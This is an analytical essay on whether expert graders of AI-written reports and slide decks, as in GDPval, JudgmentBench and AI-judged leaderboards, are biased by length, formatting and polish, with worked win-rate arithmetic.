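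The changes to the writing also differed in size. The examiners saw small corrections to spelling and punctuation, while the economists saw the result of six hours' work by two professionals, which included restructuring. Even if both groups were equally sensitive to writing, the economists should have shown the larger effect. All the estimates are also imprecise, and their plausible ranges overlap.

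The economists and the examiners had about the same amount of time to read, so reading time can't explain the difference between them, and comparing them can't show what happens when an expert spends an hour or more on a document. A better test would give experts in one field the same documents with different time limits, and vary the quality of the writing and the number of mistakes separately. If the writing mattered less with more time and the mistakes mattered more, that would be good evidence that careful reading protects experts from being swayed by good writing.

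## Which effects should be expected when experts grade AI-written reports and slide decks?

Expert graders will probably favour AI-written work that is longer and looks more complete, while repeated claims and clear type should make little difference to them. This prediction comes from the experiments described so far, most of which gave judges a short text and a few minutes to read it. Graders in GDPval, the best-documented case of professionals grading AI work, have far longer.

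### An hour for each comparison

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including accounting, law and nursing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task comes with a document, spreadsheet, slide deck or other deliverable made by a human expert. OpenAI recruited other experts from the same occupations to grade deliverables for 220 of the tasks. Each grader sees the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables and explains the ranking in writing.

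Each comparison took over an hour on average. Experts grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes, about a quarter of the time a professional would need to do the task. That is enough time to read both deliverables and check many of the figures, but not to redo the work.

Two graders who scored the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, with a tie against a win counting as half an agreement. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. If there were no ties, one deliverable in each pair were always better, and each grader independently picked it with probability p, they would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.71 when p is about 0.82. So graders could be right about 80% of the time, but we can't confirm this from agreement alone, because graders who share a taste for tidy layouts also agree. When OpenAI asked other experts to look at GPT-5 deliverables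 that had lost to the human version, 23% of their ratings put GPT-5's version ahead.

The blinding was also imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its own name. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025), participants read two unlabelled texts on one topic, and about nine in ten correctly identified the AI-written one. Their ratings of its logic tended to follow their existing opinions of AI. A grader who recognises an AI's style could therefore mark the work up or down for reasons unrelated to polish.

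Models have improved quickly on this test. In the 2025 paper, deliverables from the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied against the human ones 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures count ties as successes, so work equal in quality to the human work would score above 50% if there were any ties. If a fifth of comparisons were ties and equal work won half of the rest, it would score 60%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts the plain win rate by default for this benchmark.

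### A better prompt raised the win rate by five points

Some 2025 results suggest that polish may help documents win comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher overall than GPT-5, although GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy and Claude was strongest on looks, such as document formatting and slide layout. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude won 48% of comparisons on slide decks but only 14% on plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work, so that gap may have little to do with design.

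GPT-5 did better with a prompt that instructed it to check its work for correctness, turn each page or slide into an image and inspect it, and avoid unusual characters and unnecessary words. The share of runs in which it inspected its own deliverables rose from 15% to 97%. Black squares, which had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and the share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Its win rate against human experts rose by 5 percentage points.

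This gain cannot be attributed to polish, because the prompt also made the model compare its deliverable with the instructions, which could have caught missing content. Around the same time, the researchers gave the model some internet access and had a GPT-5 judge pick the best of four attempts, and both changes could improve the substance. The formatting repairs were not purely cosmetic either, since a client can't use a figure that runs off the edge of a slide.

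Researchers could isolate the effect of polish by fixing only the layout of finished deliverables and having experts compare both versions with the same human work. They would also need to ask about accuracy separately, because a better layout can fairly change which work experts prefer overall but shouldn't change which they judge more accurate.

### What decides whether an effect carries over

How far the earlier results apply to these graders should depend on whether they can check the content, whether they have time to, whether they think the cue is informative, and whether they see the two documents side by side.

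GDPval's graders can check more than most participants in the earlier experiments could. About two thirds of the tasks require at least one reference file, so an accountant could look up whether the vans covered 140,000 or 410,000 miles. Claims that the files don't cover are harder to check. In the experiment by Cun and colleagues, some people who preferred the AI-written text praised the studies it cited as evidence, but the AI had invented them.

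Time helps only if graders use it for checking. An hour for two deliverables is about half an hour each, far more than the four or five minutes the economists and chemistry examiners spent, but graders may check less when the writing is confident. In one experiment, confident advice made people less willing to pay for feedback. Length may affect checking too. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people answered questions after reading a language model's response. They were right about 71% to 81% of the time when the model was right, and 25% to 54% when it was wrong. Overall, they were more accurate after medium-length responses than after short or long ones.

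Graders may have good reason to treat a professional appearance as informative, because some GDPval tasks explicitly require it. In the example on the *GDPval* conference poster, a golf club's concierge has to produce an easy-to-follow, "professionally branded" guide to reservations. Graders would be wrong to ignore how that guide is designed, or to take the design as evidence that the reservation steps are correct.

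Judging a document by its polish was safer when only careful people produced polished work. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that a rough draft of a scientific paper once gave reviewers some idea of how much effort had gone into the study, but AI can now present thin results with fluent prose and clean figures. University applications show a similar change. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), researchers scored essays with a language model whose ratings they had matched to those of admissions officers. With AI, the essays improved a lot in grammar, style and clarity, but less in substance, such as how well they answered the question. A grader who learned to trust polish before these tools existed will probably trust it too much now.

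Repetition and irrelevant neuroscience influenced judgments more when the same people compared items with and without them. Seeing two reports side by side could therefore strengthen such effects, but it could also make padding easier to notice. The experiments on whole documents did not test which tendency is stronger.

### Predictions for each effect

The table applies these conditions to the effects in the earlier sections. The last column is inference, because nobody has measured these effects separately in graders who had an hour and the reference files.

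| Effect | Judges tested | Size found | Prediction for expert graders (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Mostly students and online participants, on trivia | g = 0.37, but 0.10 if they judged truth at first sight | Close to zero for claims they check, small for the rest |
| Visual clarity | Students and online participants, on single sentences | d = 0.13 in a 2015 paper, none in 2025 replications | No effect on how true claims seem |
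| Surface errors | Teachers and trainees on school essays; chemistry examiners on exam scripts | d = −0.38 for spelling and −0.56 for grammar; 0.42 logits for examiners, possibly zero | A small loss, more often for the human's document |
| Halo from design | Mostly students and consumers, on websites, pictures and charts | Little or no effect of brain images and redundant charts in replications | Small for accuracy, larger for overall preference, where much of it is fair |
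| Confidence | Students and online participants; management reviewers | d = 0.18 in favour of certainty; d = 0.41 in favour of hedging among reviewers | A gain if mistakes go unnoticed, a loss if graders find them |
| Length | Trained raters on essays; machine-learning researchers on peer reviews | r = 0.5 to 0.7 for essays; d of about 0.5 for padding | A gain, but a loss if the document exceeds a set limit |
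| Completeness | Chemistry examiners; machine-learning researchers | 0.85 logits for wrong answers over blanks; padded reviews rated better for coverage 71% of the time | A gain, partly fair |

The predictions for length and completeness are the best supported, because domain experts showed both effects when judging material from their own field. The evidence for repetition and visual clarity comes almost entirely from people who could not check the statements, and the effect of visual clarity is doubtful even in that group.

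Spelling mistakes will mostly count against the human expert's version, because the models' surface errors were more likely to be black squares and cut-off text. If graders react more to the presence of mistakes than to their number, as the spelling experiments suggest, one broken slide could lower a deck's grade nearly as much as several.

The effect of design is the hardest to predict, because the failed replications did not test page or slide layout. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific texts with versions paraphrased by a language model. They preferred the paraphrases most strongly for clarity and excitement and much less strongly for authenticity, and they disagreed with one another about both authenticity and trustworthiness. This is some evidence against a strong halo effect, which should have made the clearer texts seem more trustworthy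 to nearly everyone.

### How much a small bias changes a win rate

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a model of comparisons in 1927 that converts an effect size into a win rate. Suppose that a grader's impression of a report is its real quality plus a random error, and that these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors for two reports are independent, the difference between the two impressions has a standard deviation of √2. If the reports are equally good but one has an advantage of δ from its form, its chance of winning is

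P = Φ(δ / √2),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The table also includes the two effects from the chemistry exam, for which the logit formula gives the win rate directly.

| Advantage from form | Wins against equally good work |
|---|---|
| δ = 0.2 (professional editing of economics papers) | 56% |
| δ = 0.5 (padded peer reviews) | 64% |
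| 0.42 logits (better English in exam scripts) | 60% |
| 0.85 logits (wrong answers instead of blanks) | 70% |

These figures assume that there are no ties, that the advantage is the same for every document and grader, and that the effect size uses the right standard deviation. The last assumption is doubtful, because an experiment's standard deviation usually includes real differences in quality between documents, while the model's should include only the random error in judging equally good ones. If real differences made up half the variance in the economists' ratings, the right δ would be 0.2 / √0.5, or 0.28, and the edited paper would win 58% of the time.

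A grader's errors on the two reports may also be correlated. A grader who misunderstands the client's problem will misjudge both reports in the same way, and the shared error cancels out when the reports are compared. If the correlation is ρ, the formula becomes Φ(δ / √(2(1 − ρ))). With ρ at 0.5, a report with an advantage of 0.5 wins 69% of comparisons instead of 64%. Both corrections raise the win rate, but more time and better checking should make δ smaller.

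Bias changes the results of comparisons most when the two pieces of work are close in quality. Suppose a model's reports are half a standard deviation worse than a professional's. Without bias, they would win 36% of comparisons. If their form gave them an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations, they would win 42%, and with an advantage of 0.5 they would win 50%, so the model would seem to equal the professional. If the model's reports were two standard deviations worse, an advantage of 0.2 would raise their win rate only from about 8% to 10%.

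The same arithmetic suggests that presentation effects alone cannot explain the latest results. If ties count as wins and the gap in quality is the same on every task, removing a presentation advantage of 0.5 would lower GPT-5.5's score from 84.9% to about 75%, and removing one of 0.2 would lower it to about 81%. A bias would have mattered more in 2025, when the best model scored close to 50%.

Collecting more grades does not remove a bias. GDPval's headline figures come from nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 in all. If those comparisons were independent, the random error in a win rate would be only about one percentage point, but they could all share the same six-point bias towards longer or tidier work. Agreement between graders would not reveal the bias either. If 56% of graders prefer the more polished of two equally good reports, two graders agree 51% of the time, compared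 with 50% if there were no bias.

If GPT-5's win rate started at 39%, the figure Patwardhan and colleagues use in their cost analysis, its rise to 44% with the improved prompt is a gain of about 0.18 standard deviations. That is close to the effect of professional editing on economists' judgments, but the prompt could also have improved the substance.

### Lawyers and the longer document

The best test of the prediction about length comes from legal work. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge answers to 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the answers under instructions to produce excellent, good and intermediate versions for each task, which differed in qualities such as depth, precision and reasoning. For some tasks the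 lawyers chose between two versions, and for others they scored each version with a rubric written by legal experts.

In direct comparisons, the lawyers preferred the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time. Their rubric scores put it ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes and a rubric score 4.7 minutes. However, the version meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so the apparent accuracy advantage of pairwise grading may reflect a preference for length.

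Yang and colleagues therefore brought 12 of the lawyers back to judge pairs they had seen before, but with the weaker version now the longer one. They kept the excellent version and had the model rewrite the weaker one to exceed it by about as many words as it had previously fallen short. For example, if the excellent version had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target for the rewrite was 2,000. The table shows how often the lawyers chose the excellent version.

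| Comparison | Judgments | Excellent version longer | Excellent version shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

To separate length from everything else, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps the excellent version as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the contribution of length to the win rate and Q that of other differences, then

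0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L and 0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L,

which gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q. About two thirds of the original preference for the excellent version was therefore associated with length. In Thurstone's units, the contribution of length is about 0.49 standard deviations, almost the same as the effect of padding on machine-learning researchers. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval for L of 5.7 to 20.5 points.

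This result doesn't prove a bias, because the model wrote a new, longer answer that may have covered points the shorter one missed. In the peer-review trial, the experimenters tried to add nothing useful. Lawyers also have good reasons to value answers that deal with exceptions and unlikely cases. Yang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. But the lawyers were not reliably more likely to choose the longer answer when the gap in length was larger, so they may have responded to which answer was longer rather than how much material it added.

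The lawyers also worked fast. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, enough to read about 480 words at 250 words a minute, but the median difference in length between two versions was about 595 words. Each lawyer judged three versions in three pairs, so some reading would have carried over from one comparison to the next. But three comparisons at the median time take less than six minutes, and some lawyers probably chose between documents they had only skimmed. Graders who spend over an hour should be less affected, but researchers have not repeated the reversal with that much time.

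If lawyers identified the "excellent" version partly by its length, some of pairwise grading's advantage over rubrics came from a cue that may have affected rubric scores less. But the rubrics often failed to distinguish between versions, with about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria ending in ties. Pairwise grading may capture an expert's overall judgment better but also be more influenced by length.

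*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that annotators, whose choices developers use to train language models, also tend to pick the longer response when they compare AI outputs. Some of this preference may not be bias. The paper cites two methods of stopping models from learning to favour length that made them worse at predicting people's preferences overall, and more than doubled their failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

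### Readers trained in creative writing

If experts resist smooth prose better than other people do, the two groups should judge the same texts differently. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested this with literary writing in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. Three AI models and writers from leading American graduate programmes wrote excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of a famous author. Then 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which.

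The researchers produced some of the AI excerpts by giving models instructions and examples, and others by first fine-tuning ChatGPT, meaning that they trained it further on the author's complete works. The table shows how often readers preferred the AI excerpt for writing quality. The figures for fine-tuned AI are the published estimates, and the others follow from the published odds ratios.

| Readers | Prompted AI preferred | Fine-tuned AI preferred |
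|---|---|---|
| Trained in creative writing | 27% | 58% |
| Other college-educated readers | 57% | 70% |

The trained readers clearly rejected the prompted AI writing, while the other readers mildly preferred it. In a related paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 expert judges chose the human excerpt over prompted AI in 82.7% of comparisons, while 131 lay judges consistently favoured the AI. The lay judges mostly explained their choices by flow, organisation and clarity, often saying a text was easier to follow. The experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery, syntax and the characters' inner lives.

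Those explanations suggest that lay readers rewarded ease of reading and that experts looked for something else. The experts preferred fine-tuned AI to human writers, so they were not simply hostile to machines. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the change in the experts' preference to the loss of stylistic quirks such as clichés. Before fine-tuning, the more confidently a detection program classed an excerpt as AI-written, the less the experts liked it. After fine-tuning, this link mostly disappeared.

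The experts were judging prose, their own subject, an advantage that professional graders may lack. They had also written the human excerpts, although none judged their own, so they may have shared the tastes of the writers they judged. An accountant is an expert on leases but may be no better than other readers at spotting empty phrases, which fits the earlier experiment with a meaningless equation. Accountants are therefore likely to be better at spotting a false claim about tax than at noticing that a smooth paragraph says little.

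Experts and lay people also judged messages of emotional support differently. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 components of empathy. Their median agreement with the experts was 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers suggest that crowdworkers may replace a complex judgment with a simpler emotional one. Both studies suggest that experts may not react to AI writing as online participants do, at least when they are experts in the quality they are judging.

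### When AI models do the grading

Expert grading is slow and expensive, and some of the newest scores come from AI judges instead. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes rankings for GDPval-AA, a version of the GDPval benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports GDPval-AA scores but no win rate against human experts. OpenAI's launch materials for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 included no GDPval result, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*.

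*WorkFactory* (2026) includes instructions for an AI judge on GDPval-AA that address several of the problems described here. The judge should not guess a model's identity from its style, should look at images of the pages as well as the text, and should not accept a document's claim to be correct as proof. Including these instructions does not establish that they work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the first version of their AI judge agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

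AI judges may be more sensitive to formatting than people are. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared human annotators with five AI judges on the same 30 pairs of responses. One response in each pair had headers, bullets and bold type, and the other was plain prose. Four of the AI judges chose the formatted version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. The fifth, GPT-4o, roughly matched the human preference. The sample was small, and the study tested formatted text, not reports or slides.

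Such a bias could easily change a ranking. GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, in which a lead of D points means an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Claude Opus 5.5's ten-point lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro corresponds to an expected win rate of 51.4%. If a judge preferred one model's formatting enough to choose it in 56% of comparisons between equally good deliverables, that model would gain about 42 points. A bias that favoured all three models equally would leave their order unchanged, so its effect on the order depends on how much their presentation differs.
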